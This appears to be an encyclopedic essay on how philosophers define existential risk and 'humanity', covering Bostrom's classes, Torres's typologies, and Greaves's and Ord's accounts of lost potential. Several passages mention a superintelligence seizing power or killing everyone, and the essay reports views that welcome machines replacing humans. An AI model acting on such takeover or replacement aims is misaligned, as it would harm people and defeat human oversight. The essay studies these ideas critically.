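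A **bang** is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life in a fairly sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely scenario. Someone releases tiny robots that feed on organic matter and copy themselves until they have eaten the biosphere. He thought such a robot would be considerably easier to design than a defence against it, so the weapon would probably become possible first, leaving a dangerous period without a defence.

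Bostrom offered the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion, and it reflects the setting he wrote in. Nuclear war came second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. An engineered virus was fifth, natural pandemics ninth and asteroids tenth.

In a **crunch**, human life continues but people permanently lose the chance of becoming posthuman. Bostrom imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and uses surveillance or mind control to make rebellion impossible. A crunch can be comfortable for the people who live in it. Bostrom compared his scenario to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose citizens are mostly content.

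A **shriek** occurs when humanity reaches some form of posthumanity, but only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In Bostrom's example, a human mind is copied from a brain to a computer. This upload improves its own intelligence, uses the improvement to find further ones, and soon has far more power than everyone else. If it then stops other people from uploading, the posthuman world may reflect the preferences of one selfish individual.

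In a **whimper**, a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything of value. In the main scenario, this happens through evolution. Uploads and intelligent machines could copy themselves almost instantly, so competition among them might change the population very quickly. "Hobbyists", which spent some of their resources on play, art or anything else without economic use, would lose ground to those that spent everything on growth. Perfectly enforced property rights might let the hobbyists survive as a shrinking minority, but without such rights they would probably die out. Bostrom added that the winners might not be conscious.

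A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but it would then grow more slowly than societies that did not. Bostrom thought the only lasting solution might be a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agent at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

This remedy for whimpers could produce a crunch or a shriek. In the 2009 article Bostrom noted that in the past, when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, other countries continued to develop and could eventually invade it or force it to reform. A singleton would have no outside competitor to correct its mistakes. To avoid all four classes of risk, a civilisation may therefore need a central power that is strong enough to restrain competition but can never become a permanent tyranny.

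The classes describe outcomes, and the same cause can lead to several of them. A superintelligence with badly chosen goals might kill everyone, which would be a bang, or maintain a narrow and disappointing posthuman world, which would be a shriek. An intolerant world government appears in the paper as both a crunch and a shriek, depending on whether it takes control before or after people become posthuman.

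### The estimate of at least 25 per cent

Bostrom wrote that, in his subjective opinion, it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and the best estimate might be considerably higher. The figure covers all four classes, though he thought a crunch much less likely than a bang.

Bostrom described two ways to estimate the risk. The direct way is to list every route to disaster, give each a probability and subtract the total from one to get the probability of avoiding disaster. He ranked the routes in each class but did not give them probabilities, so he did not do this calculation. The indirect way is to reason from general facts, several of which he discussed, without guessing about particular inventions.

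Bostrom considered what the absence of any sign of extraterrestrial life implies about humanity's prospects. If technological civilisations often arose and spread through space, astronomers should have noticed one. Some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation visible from afar must therefore be extremely improbable, and if that step is still ahead of us, humanity will probably fail to take it. But Bostrom thought the step could just as well lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of life or the evolution of complex cells, so he could conclude little from the argument. He added that finding independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news, since it would rule out some of the explanations that place the improbable step behind us.

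Bostrom also used his own simulation argument. He argued that people who do not believe they live in a computer simulation must accept either that humanity will almost certainly never become posthuman, or that posthuman civilisations almost never run large numbers of simulations of people like their ancestors. This narrows the range of hopeful futures, but an optimist can accept the second possibility.

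Humanity's long survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if disasters had sterilised nearly every Earth-like planet, anyone able to think about the question would be living on one that was spared. Bostrom suspected that films and novels bias people's judgement, because audiences prefer stories in which heroes repel an invasion to stories in which humanity suddenly dies out. He did not rely on the doomsday argument, which had influenced Leslie's estimate, because he thought some of the conditions for applying it were not met.

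These considerations are reasons not to be complacent, but none of them gives a probability. Bostrom said he had no room to explain in detail how he had combined them, so a reader who prefers 5 per cent cannot tell where their reasoning differs from his. He also said that even a probability of about 1 per cent would justify serious attention, and that is a safer basis for his case for studying the subject.

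The 2002 estimate also has no time limit. In 2009 Bostrom restated it as a claim about this century, which makes it much stronger. A 25 per cent chance of disaster within a hundred years equals a constant risk of about 0.29 per cent a year, while the same chance over a thousand years equals about 0.03 per cent a year. Without a limit, the figure would also have to cover his scenario in which hostile aliens conquer an intergalactic civilisation in the distant future.

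In the same article he compared his figure with Leslie's 30 per cent over five centuries and with the astronomer Martin Rees's view that humanity has no better than an even chance of surviving the 21st century. The similarity is less significant than it looks because Leslie was estimating extinction, Rees, according to Beard and Torres, was mainly concerned with civilisation, and Bostrom's total included shrieks and whimpers. Bostrom also suggested that the sample was biased, since people who consider the danger severe are more likely to write books about it.

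In 2013 he described estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for the century as fairly typical, all below the minimum he had set in 2002. In one of his examples, an informal poll, experts on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for extinction by 2100. Another example, the British government's Stern Review on climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or about 9.5 per cent over a century, when calculating how much weight to give the future. He warned that the most reasonable estimate might be substantially higher or lower.

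### Odd results of the 2002 definition

Because Bostrom defined the classes by posthumanity, a lack of technological progress counts as an existential catastrophe, and he accepted this openly. If the transition to posthumanity is too difficult, humanity suffers a crunch that he called technological arrest, even if nothing else goes wrong and everyone lives well. He concluded that humanity would have no chance of avoiding existential disaster without technology, so people should not blame technology for creating the danger.

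Under Bostrom's definition, Joy's proposal could cause an existential catastrophe even though it was meant to prevent one. Humanity would keep its potential if governments gave up a few dangerous lines of research for a time, but would lose it if they permanently gave up every technology needed to become posthuman.

Technological arrest also fits badly with Bostrom's claim that existential risks are recent. For most of history, nobody could have been confident that people would ever invent writing, let alone computers. If permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe, humanity has faced a serious existential risk for as long as it has existed. Bostrom could reply that nobody could have reduced this risk, but his definition does not require that a risk be reducible.

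A long delay might also count as a shriek. Shrieks are defined by what is "desirable", and Bostrom considered the view that a desirable posthuman world would include as many as possible of the people alive today, since many of them want to live long enough to see it. On that view, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a shriek, because almost everyone alive today would die before it, unless scientists found a way to extend their lives or revive their frozen bodies. In a note he added that, on the same view, the 150,000 deaths a day around the world would already be part of a potentially existential disaster.

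He did not endorse this view and said it raised a deep problem about value, which he would not try to solve. The disagreement is close to the one between the total view and person-affecting views. Someone who cares mainly about people who already exist may regard a delay of eighty years as a disaster, but it hardly matters to someone who counts all future people equally. The 2002 definition gives different results for these two people.

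Bostrom's definitions of 2002 are plainly transhumanist, but in that paper he left open whether the future should be judged by total well-being. This counts against part of Beard and Torres's claim that his perspective rests on transhumanism and on a form of utilitarianism that adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives. The clearest evidence for the utilitarianism comes from his later work.

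The definition of bangs makes a different assumption about value, that being alive is not worse than not existing. While discussing groups that hope humans will stop reproducing, Bostrom mentioned the Greek myth in which Silenus tells King Midas that it would be better not to exist, and the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer's similar argument. If they were right, he wrote, humanity's voluntary extinction should not count as an existential disaster. It would count only if people chose it by mistake. Benatar, who thinks being born is always a harm, could therefore accept the whole definition and still deny that it covers a painless extinction.

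### The grid of 2008 and Torres's objection

Under the 2002 definitions, ageing should count as an existential risk, because it is global (it threatens everyone) and terminal (it kills the people it affects). But humanity survives ageing because new people are born. The grid classifies risks by how many people they affect and how severely, but not separately by whether the species continues.

In 2008 Bostrom and Ćirković published a larger grid in their book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. They added a column for "imperceptible" harms and a row above "global" for "transgenerational" risks, which affect people now alive and all the generations that could follow. They now defined an existential risk as one that is both transgenerational and terminal. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, attributes the change to the problem of ageing, which had a box with a question mark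 in the new grid.

Torres rejected the new grid because its rows mix two kinds of measurement. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how many people an event affects at one time, whereas "transgenerational" describes how long its effects last. A mutation in one person's egg or sperm cells may affect a single person today and that person's descendants for ever. Such a mutation is both personal and transgenerational, but the grid has no cell for this combination.

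Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, added objections to the columns. Bostrom and Ćirković still used "terminal" for some disasters that people survive, so "terminal" and "endurable" were not mutually exclusive. They also listed "imperceptible" beside "endurable", though a harm that people barely notice is one that is very easy to endure. Defining "terminal" as death or a permanent reduction in the quality of life was also redundant, since a transgenerational event already lasts for ever.

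Torres proposed classifying each risk separately by how widely it spreads, how long it lasts and whether anyone survives. Ageing is global and terminal but only generational, because it kills every member of the population without ending the population. A survivable skin cancer is personal, endurable and generational. The destruction of all human life would be global, terminal and transgenerational.

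The objection about space and time is correct but barely weakens the concept of existential risk. An event that affects everyone forever is at the far end of both scales, so it remains in the worst category however one draws the grid. The rearrangement mainly helps classify smaller risks, such as inherited mutations. The complaint about "terminal" matters more, because a reader who takes the word literally will think existential risks must involve extinction. Torres at first wanted to reserve "existential risk" for extinction but later accepted that it also covers some survivable disasters, since a permanent global tyranny could also rule out any worthwhile future.

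### The new wording of 2013

Bostrom had dropped "terminal" two years before Torres's essays. In the 2013 grid, an existential risk is at least "pan-generational" in scope and at least "crushing" in severity. A pan-generational event affects humanity over all, or almost all, future generations, while a trans-generational one affects many generations. This distinction excludes ageing, which may kill people for many generations, but if someone finds a cure, later generations will escape it. A crushing event causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life.

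The words "at least" allow for something worse. Bostrom mentioned "cosmic" scope, for a disaster that would also prevent intelligent beings from arising in other parts of the universe, and "hellish" severity, for conditions much worse than death, but he explored neither. The new grid still puts space and time in one column and has a category for imperceptible harms, so most of Torres's criticisms apply to it too.

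Bostrom also changed the definition itself in 2013. An existential risk was now one that could either cause the "premature extinction" of the intelligent life that arose on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce the potential such life has for "desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes the extinction that physics will eventually make unavoidable, which he had ruled out in a separate explanation in 2002. In 2013 he added that dying out in the heat death of the universe would be an existential success if humanity had first realised a reasonably large part of its potential.

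The phrase "desirable future development" makes explicit that only some kinds of potential matter. A regime that permanently lost the ability to torture people would lose a potential, but nobody would call this a catastrophe. The phrase also leaves open who decides what is desirable, a question the next changes answer only in part.

Bostrom's largest change was to replace posthumanity with technological maturity, meaning capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest level feasible. His examples include spaceships that build copies of themselves, major changes to human biology, and conscious or superintelligent machines. A civilisation is technologically mature if it could develop and deploy such technologies quickly and easily, even if it chooses not to.

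This change matters to people who do not want to become posthuman. A future society that could redesign human bodies and minds but chose not to would have failed to reach posthumanity as Bostrom defined it in 2002. By the 2013 definition, it would be technologically mature, and if it used its abilities well in other ways, it need not have suffered a catastrophe. Transhumanism remains part of the definition, however. A society that could never develop such technology would still count as having stagnated, and Bostrom wrote that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

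### The new classes

Technological maturity also supplied the boundaries of four new classes. They correspond roughly to the old ones:

| Class in 2002 | Class in 2013 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Human extinction | Extinction no longer has to be sudden, but it has to come before technological maturity |
| Crunches | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives without reaching technological maturity, instead of without becoming posthuman |
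| Shrieks | Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity but can achieve only a small part of the possible value |
| Whimpers | Flawed realisation or subsequent ruination | The class depends on whether the decline was built in from the start or caused by later events |

Bostrom's 2013 class of human extinction covers a case that his 2002 classes left out, in which birth rates fall slowly until nobody is left. This end would not be sudden enough for a bang, and it would not be a crunch because human life would not continue. Nor would it be a shriek or a whimper, because no posthuman civilisation would have arisen.

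Bostrom divided permanent stagnation into three kinds. Civilisation may collapse and never recover, it may stay for ever at a level short of maturity, or it may keep collapsing and recovering. He thought endless repetition unlikely, because the longer the pattern lasts, the more chances humanity has to reach maturity or die out. If each cycle has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, the chance that the pattern survives a hundred cycles is $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000. The same reasoning applies to a civilisation that stays at one level, unless something holds it there, such as a government that nobody can overthrow.

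The boundary between extinction and stagnation is less clear than it appears in the table. Bostrom defined premature extinction as extinction before technological maturity. But a civilisation that never reaches maturity will also die out eventually, at the latest when the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, so on a literal reading every case of permanent stagnation ends as a case of human extinction. He presumably meant to distinguish early extinction from long survival without progress, but his definition gives no cutoff for "early".

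A flawed realisation can take two forms. In one, humanity develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. Bostrom's example is a wealthy civilisation of intelligent machines that have replaced humans but are not conscious, so nobody enjoys the wealth. In the other, the mature civilisation starts well but is certain to decay, perhaps because it has split into competing factions that can never reunite. The evolutionary whimper of 2002 belongs to this second form if the competition that causes it is unavoidable from the start.

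Subsequent ruination covers civilisations that reach maturity with good prospects but lose them later, for instance by meeting hostile aliens. Bostrom saw no need to work on this class now, since people today can affect it only by helping humanity reach maturity in good condition. Estimates of the value of preventing earlier catastrophes still have to allow for it, because prevention is worth much less if the future is ruined soon afterwards.

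### Catastrophes that might not be bad

In 2013 Bostrom stated the moral assumptions behind his grid. He supposed that people's lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. These assumptions are close to the total view. He described them as a simplified version of one important class of theories and did not claim to have shown they were true.

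These assumptions remove the problem of delay. A delay of eighty years, which might have counted as an existential catastrophe under the 2002 definition, is now insignificant, and Bostrom called even a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the future that could follow. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will still object, since nearly all of them would be dead long before the good future arrived.

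Bostrom dealt differently with the assumption that existence is not worse than non-existence. All premature extinction now counts as an existential catastrophe, even if some theories of value would judge it fairly harmless. In his words, it is "on no account a conceptual truth" that existential catastrophes are bad. One catastrophe might even do good by preventing a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. For instance, a war that ended civilisation for ever might stop a regime that was about to torture everyone for as long as the species lasted.

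Benatar can therefore agree that a painless end to humanity would be an existential catastrophe and still welcome it. This makes the classification easier to use, because people can agree on what happened without agreeing on whether it was bad. However, they cannot conclude from the word "catastrophe" alone that someone ought to prevent the event; they also need a separate argument about value.

Bostrom said that two of the four classes, human extinction and permanent stagnation, have purely descriptive criteria, whereas flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a judgement about value. Nobody can tell whether a civilisation has achieved only a small part of what was possible without deciding what is worth achieving. He thought some of these judgements would be easy. For example, almost everyone would agree that a small, miserable population living in a ruined ecosystem, with powerful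 technology it never used, had realised its potential very badly.

Bostrom treated uncertainty about values much like uncertainty about facts. If people know exactly what will happen but have reason to think it might be existentially bad, they face an existential risk, even if the outcome would in fact be good. He imagined a completely reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might still choose a dismal future that looked like the best one.

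The descriptive criteria are also hard to reconcile with the main definition. Suppose a civilisation stops just short of technological maturity and lives happily for a billion years, achieving nearly everything a mature civilisation could have. This is permanent stagnation, and therefore an existential catastrophe, by the definition of the classes, but not by the main definition, because the loss of potential is not drastic. Extinction raises a similar difficulty. Bostrom began his account of the grid by saying that a risk is a prospect people evaluate negatively. If premature extinction were really for the best, it would still be an existential catastrophe, but the chance of it happening would not be a risk.

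## Who has to survive: the meaning of "humanity"

Bostrom's definitions of 2002 and 2013 both refer to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and do not mention Homo sapiens. In 2013 he explained that people may have no reason to value a species as biology defines it. Biologists often count two populations as one species if their members can breed with each other. If evolution or technology changed people so much that they could no longer have had children with anyone alive today, Homo sapiens would be extinct by this test. Bostrom thought this need not be a catastrophe and might even be very desirable, depending on what people had become.

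Taken literally, Bostrom's phrase about intelligent life from Earth has some awkward results. If humans died out and another animal evolved intelligence here fifty million years later, intelligent life from Earth would exist again, but Bostrom wrote in 2009 that the fate of such a species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. A badly programmed superintelligence that kills everyone is also hard to classify. Bostrom classed this disaster as a bang, and therefore as extinction, but the machine is intelligent and comes from Earth, so his definition fits this case only if the machine does not count as life.

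Toby Ord kept the word "humanity" when he defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He singled out humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, not because only humans matter. A planet of animals without moral agents might contain a great deal of happiness and suffering, but nobody on it could set out to make things better. Ord added that if people ever give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" should include them. His test is therefore moral agency, whereas Bostrom's is intelligence, so a brilliant machine that ignored every moral argument would count under Bostrom's definition but not under Ord's.

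### From "the human species" to "intelligent, sentient life"

Greaves reaches a definition close to Bostrom's by starting with the simplest one and changing it whenever a counterexample shows that it is wrong. She begins with the proposal that an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is "the extinction of the human species". She then makes four changes:

- "Extinction" becomes "premature extinction", which leaves out the extinction that physics will eventually force.
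- "The human species" becomes "intelligent and sentient life on Earth". Humans might evolve into another species, or genetically enhanced people, artificial intelligence or a mutated competitor species might take their place. None of this need be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the new beings have the qualities that made humans special.
- "On Earth" has to go, because Earth might become uninhabitable after people had settled comfortably on other planets.
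- "Earth-originating" takes its place. Without it, the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation somewhere in the universe would mean that the death of everyone from Earth was not a catastrophe.

The resulting definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Greaves thinks this is about the best definition that mentions only extinction, though it omits catastrophes that people survive.

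Greaves adds the word "sentient" to Bostrom's phrase because she thinks humans are special in two ways. They have a greater capacity for well-being than most other animals, and their intelligence has let them develop technology that supports far more people at a far higher standard of living. Their intelligence also gives them the only realistic prospect of settling other worlds. Sentience makes a life matter to whoever lives it. On this account, intelligence is valuable mostly because it makes more and better lives possible.

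Greaves allows an exception to her definition in a footnote. An artificial intelligence that feels nothing might take over and humans might die out, but the machine might then create large numbers of other beings who live very well. Read literally, her definition implies that intelligent, sentient life from Earth would have ended with the last human, at least for a time. Greaves says this need not be an existential catastrophe. She ultimately wants to preserve a long future containing many good lives, and it does not matter much to her who lives them.

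### Torres's kinds of extinction

It helps to distinguish the ways humanity could disappear before asking which would be bad. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, says there are at least six types of human extinction and defines three of them.

Terminal extinction occurs when Homo sapiens disappears for ever, whether or not something replaces it. For example, genetic engineers might produce a new species of people who never age, after which the last unmodified humans die out. Final extinction occurs when Homo sapiens disappears for ever and leaves no successors, as would happen if an asteroid killed everyone before anyone had created successors. Normative extinction occurs when humans do have successors, but the successors lack something they ought to have. Torres's example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which kills everyone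 because it can use the atoms in their bodies.

The paperclip machine counts as a successor because Torres defines a successor as anything that comes after us. Taken literally, this definition is too broad. Beetles would probably survive most disasters that wiped out humanity, and if they counted as successors, final extinction would hardly ever happen. Torres presumably means something that humans have turned into or built.

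In *La dictadura del futuro*, Mantella (2026) uses another of Torres's terms, phyletic extinction, for the end of the species, and points out that phyletic and normative extinction can each happen without the other. If people copied their minds into computers and abandoned their bodies, Homo sapiens would end but the things people care about might not. In the film *Planet of the Apes* (1968), by contrast, Homo sapiens survives but has lost its humanity. Mantella's version of normative extinction is wider than the one Torres gave in 2023 because it does not require a successor.

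Biologists use "phyletic extinction" more narrowly, for a species that disappears by evolving into another. This might happen to humans over half a million years without anyone dying early. Each generation could interbreed with the one before it, so there would be no last human and no date on which the species ended.

### Finneron-Burns: bodies, reason, culture and flourishing

What people count as humanity often depends on what they value about it, as Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’*. She starts with the dictionary definition, on which humanity is simply all living human beings. It makes extinction easy to recognise, because humanity ends when the last person dies. But she describes three cases in which people survive and many would still say that humanity had not:

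- In "Last Man Standing", a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can keep themselves alive but cannot rebuild the population.
- In "The Stupid Virus", an infection destroys everyone's ability to reason, so nobody can use complex language, make art or do science.
- In "Hell on Earth", every person lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government.

If humanity consists of certain abilities, achievements and ways of flourishing, whoever has them, then it could continue without any humans, since conscious machines might one day reason, make music and enjoy their lives. Finneron-Burns thinks many people would not accept this as the survival of humanity. But they would need to explain why human bodies matter as well as what humans do with them.

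She finds a possible explanation in the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between objective and subjective value. It may make no difference from the point of view of the universe whether humans or robots write the symphonies, but it can still matter to humans, because they feel kinship with their own kind. She therefore defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". By this definition, humanity ends in all three of her cases, and also if machines replace people, however happy the machines are.

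The three cases do not quite establish this. They show that survivors might lose what made their survival valuable, but something can lose its value without ceasing to exist. Finneron-Burns cites Bostrom's remark that a small population living in misery would be an existential catastrophe, but Bostrom's definition also covers the loss of potential, so he did not need to say that humanity had ended.

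Flourishing is the hardest part of her definition to accept. It implies that if everyone were miserable for a century and their descendants then lived well, humanity would have gone extinct and come back, even though people had children throughout. When she discusses Johann Frick, she considers the alternative that flourishing makes humanity valuable but is not part of what humanity is. This would avoid the problem, since one could then say that humanity survives in "Hell on Earth" but may no longer be worth prolonging.

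Finneron-Burns's definition also separates humanity from the individuals who make it up at any one time. She compares humanity to a forest, which can outlive all its present trees but needs new ones to replace them. Something good for humanity may therefore be bad for some of its members. For example, very deep cuts in consumption might help humanity last longer by limiting climate change, but leave the people who made them worse off.

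### When machines carry on

In one hypothetical case, humans die out without anyone being killed. Over several centuries people choose to have fewer and fewer children, and the last human dies peacefully of old age. Machines that humans built look after the last people and then continue by themselves. They do science, compose music, argue about justice and eventually reach technological maturity. In one version the machines are conscious and enjoy their lives, and in the other they behave in exactly the same way but feel nothing.

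| Account | Conscious machines | Machines that feel nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Homo sapiens only | Human extinction | Human extinction |
| Bostrom | Not extinction, and not a catastrophe if their future is good enough | Not extinction, but still an existential catastrophe |
| Ord | Humanity survives if the machines are moral agents | Depends on whether a moral agent has to be conscious |
| Greaves | Neither extinction nor a catastrophe | Extinction, and a catastrophe unless the machines create other beings with good lives |
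| Torres's kinds | Terminal extinction | Terminal extinction, and also normative extinction if successors ought to be conscious |
| Finneron-Burns | Humanity is extinct | Humanity is extinct |

Bostrom and Greaves both object to the unfeeling machines, but they classify the loss differently. Bostrom counts it as a flawed realisation, like his own example of the wealthy machines that are not conscious, whereas Greaves counts it as extinction because nothing sentient and intelligent is left. An estimate of the risk of human extinction alone would include this case only under Greaves's definition.

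Ord's position is less clear. The machines argue about justice and may act on their conclusions, so they seem to respond to moral reasons. But some philosophers would say that a being that cannot feel anything does not really understand why suffering is bad. Even if the machines counted as humanity, Ord could still say that humanity had lost its potential.

Finneron-Burns treats the two versions alike, and writes that intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than human extinction. This is harder to believe when the comparison is between conscious machines and an empty planet. Someone can deny that the machines are human and still be glad that conscious beings exist. Her argument from kinship gives humans a reason to want humans to continue, but it does not show that the happiness of other beings is worth nothing.

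Some people would not regard either version as bad. They hold what Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls the "equivalence view", that human extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in dying out. Nobody in this case suffers or dies early because of the replacement, so on this view there is nothing to regret, whether or not the machines are conscious.

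The verdicts change if the machines kill everyone. Equivalence theorists and nearly everyone else would then call the extinction terrible. But on a wide definition of "humanity", it might not count as human extinction. Torres points out that Greaves and William MacAskill, in a 2021 paper, use "human" for Homo sapiens and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. If the machines qualified, more than eight billion people would have died but "humanity" would still exist. Torres thinks this would be more like genocide than omnicide, the murder of everyone.

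In the peaceful case, the machines behave identically whether or not they are conscious, so people could not learn from behaviour alone which kind they had built. On Bostrom's evidence-based account of risk, handing the world to them could therefore be an existential risk even if they were in fact conscious.

### Whether replacement can pass as survival

Torres objects that wide definitions hide a disagreement. Two people may both say they want to prevent human extinction, even though one wants Homo sapiens to survive and the other would be happy for machines to replace it. In May 2023 many AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Most readers probably understood this as a warning about their own species. Torres argued that some of the best-known signatories cared instead about whether humanity would leave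 suitable successors.

Some people have openly welcomed humanity's replacement. The roboticist Hans Moravec, author of *Mind Children* (1988), described himself as someone who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller offered a speculative argument that humans should engineer their own extinction if this would free the planet's resources for artificial creatures with better lives. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

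However, someone can use a definition that allows for human replacement without recommending it. Bostrom said that a change of species need not be a catastrophe, and someone can agree while still thinking that most such changes would be. Ord wrote that preserving humanity for ever as it is now might squander its potential, but rejecting a permanent ban on change doesn't require wanting present-day humans to disappear. Torres's quotations support the charge against Moravec, Shiller and Page much better than against everyone who uses "humanity" broadly.

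Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, goes further and classifies the wish to replace Homo sapiens with posthumans as "pro-extinctionism". The label is accurate if "extinction" means the end of the species, a condition Torres states. But it groups people who want trillions of successors with Benatar, who wants none. Because the label depends on the narrow definition, it also cannot show that this definition is right. Torres's advice to specify what "human extinction" means is more useful, since people who disagree about the word could then at least see whether they want the same future.

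The equivalence view makes Torres's objection to replacement more limited than it sounds. If extinction is bad only because of how it happens, then a voluntary and painless replacement of humanity would not be bad. Torres could still object to a few technology companies imposing replacement on everyone else, or doubt that it would ever be painless. However, Torres holds the equivalence view "with some qualifications" and is sympathetic to some accounts on which the end of humanity would be a further loss.

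Defenders of wide definitions reply that belonging to a species is not what matters. Even Mantella, who opposes longtermism, the view that priorities should depend largely on the distant future, makes this point. He suspects that people would happily stop being Homo sapiens if they could still feel, think, speak and judge, and even more happily if they also gained longer or better lives.

Mantella is probably right about many people, but his example concerns people who live through the change. It is much less clear that they would accept dying out so that somebody else could have these abilities. A woman who would gladly exchange her body for a more durable one might not want to leave her house to a stranger, even one who would enjoy it more. Mantella's example therefore supports Bostrom's claim about people who gradually change into another species better than Greaves's claim about an unrelated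 species that takes over.

Greaves can answer that she is judging the outcome impartially, so it does not matter whether the people who enjoy the future are the same people, their descendants or strangers. Finneron-Burns can reply that humans are entitled to some partiality towards their own kind. Neither can settle the disagreement by appealing to the definition of "humanity", because each has chosen a definition that fits her view of what is worth preserving.

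It could also become hard to tell whether humanity had changed or been replaced. In a July 2026 article listed on The Nation's *Émile Torres* page, Torres writes that many people are growing used to the push to digitise the whole world, including humanity. If people handed their abilities to machines one at a time, they might never face a single decision about whether to let Homo sapiens end. They might also disagree, at every stage, about whether the beings who remained were still themselves.

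## What it means to lose potential permanently and drastically

Even if everyone agreed on who has to survive, survival would not be enough to avoid an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a superintelligent machine that takes power, creates a future with almost no value and keeps some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". On his account, humanity loses its potential when it becomes locked into a bad set of futures, which might include only worlds without humans, only worlds without civilisation, or only dystopias that nobody can end. In a 2019 talk, Ord called permanent collapse of civilisation "a world in ruins" and permanent dystopia "a world in chains".

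He deliberately did not say how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. The simplest answer is that potential is just the set of all futures still open. Kritika Maheshwari argues in her review of the book, *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, that this would include futures full of war and genocide, so extinction would be bad partly because it ruled those out. She suggests counting only the good futures, or saying that extinction is bad because humanity then fails to fulfil its positive potential. Either way, the definition still needs a way to turn a set of futures, some likely and some not, into an amount that can shrink.

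Ord had already helped to propose such an amount in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015), which defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined a totalitarian regime that rules the world for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, even though humanity's prospects ended when the regime took over. Bostrom's 2013 definition correctly puts the catastrophe at the takeover.

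Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined a totalitarian takeover that humanity has a slight chance of escaping. If Bostrom's definition excludes this takeover, it leaves out the kind of event that people should try to prevent. If it includes the takeover and people do escape, the loss was not permanent. They concluded that potential comes in degrees. Greaves later examined three ways of measuring potential.

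### The best future still possible

Potential might be the value of the best future that remains possible. People sometimes think about their own lives this way. For example, someone who skips a party may forever lose the chance of a lifelong relationship with a person they would have met there. On this definition, potential can fall or stay the same but never rise, because a future that is impossible now presumably cannot become possible later.

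Greaves rejects this measure partly because events may never make a future strictly impossible. The person who missed the party could still meet the same partner elsewhere. Even after human extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom back in its place. This is extremely improbable, but the measure depends only on how good the best possible future is, not on how probable it is, so even extinction might leave humanity's potential unchanged.

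Her other objection is more practical. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and has a 99 per cent chance of lasting until humanity dies out. As an illustration, let a free future be worth 100, the dictatorship 2 and extinction 0, and assume that humanity was certain of a free future before the takeover. The expected value afterwards is

$$0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 100 = 2.98$$

The best possible future is still worth 100, because people might escape. If potential is the value of the best possible future, humanity has lost no potential, which cannot be right.

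If probabilities matter at all, it seems better to weight every future by its probability than to count only realistic possibilities, meaning those above some cutoff. If we ignored any future with a probability below, say, 2 per cent, a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of escape would destroy nearly all of humanity's potential, and one with a 3 per cent chance would destroy none of it, even though their expected values, 2.98 and 4.94, are not very different.

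### Potential as expected value

If potential is expected value, the takeover destroys 97 per cent of it, even though people might escape. Greaves thinks this is the best way to understand potential, so she would drop the word from the official definition and refer directly to expected value.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote that humanity would suffer a second existential catastrophe if it later lost the chance of escape, because it would lose most of its remaining expected value. Whether the loss is that large depends on how bad the regime is. In the example, losing the chance of escape lowers expected value from 2.98 to 2, or by only a third. If life under the regime were worth 0.1 instead of 2, expected value would fall from about 1.1 to 0.1, or by 91 per cent.

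Even then, the second loss would be about 1 unit, compared with nearly 99 from the takeover. Both count as existential catastrophes because the definition compares each loss with what humanity still has at the time, so we can't tell from the term alone how much is at stake.

The expected value approach also avoids a problem with the word "potential", which suggests that humanity has a goal to reach. Ord compares humanity to a young person with most of life still ahead. Maheshwari cites a reply by James Lenman, who doubted that a species' extinction resembles a person's early death. Humanity is in its childhood if it lasts another million years and in its old age if it ends tomorrow. We can compare the expected value of different futures without deciding which stage of life humanity has reached.

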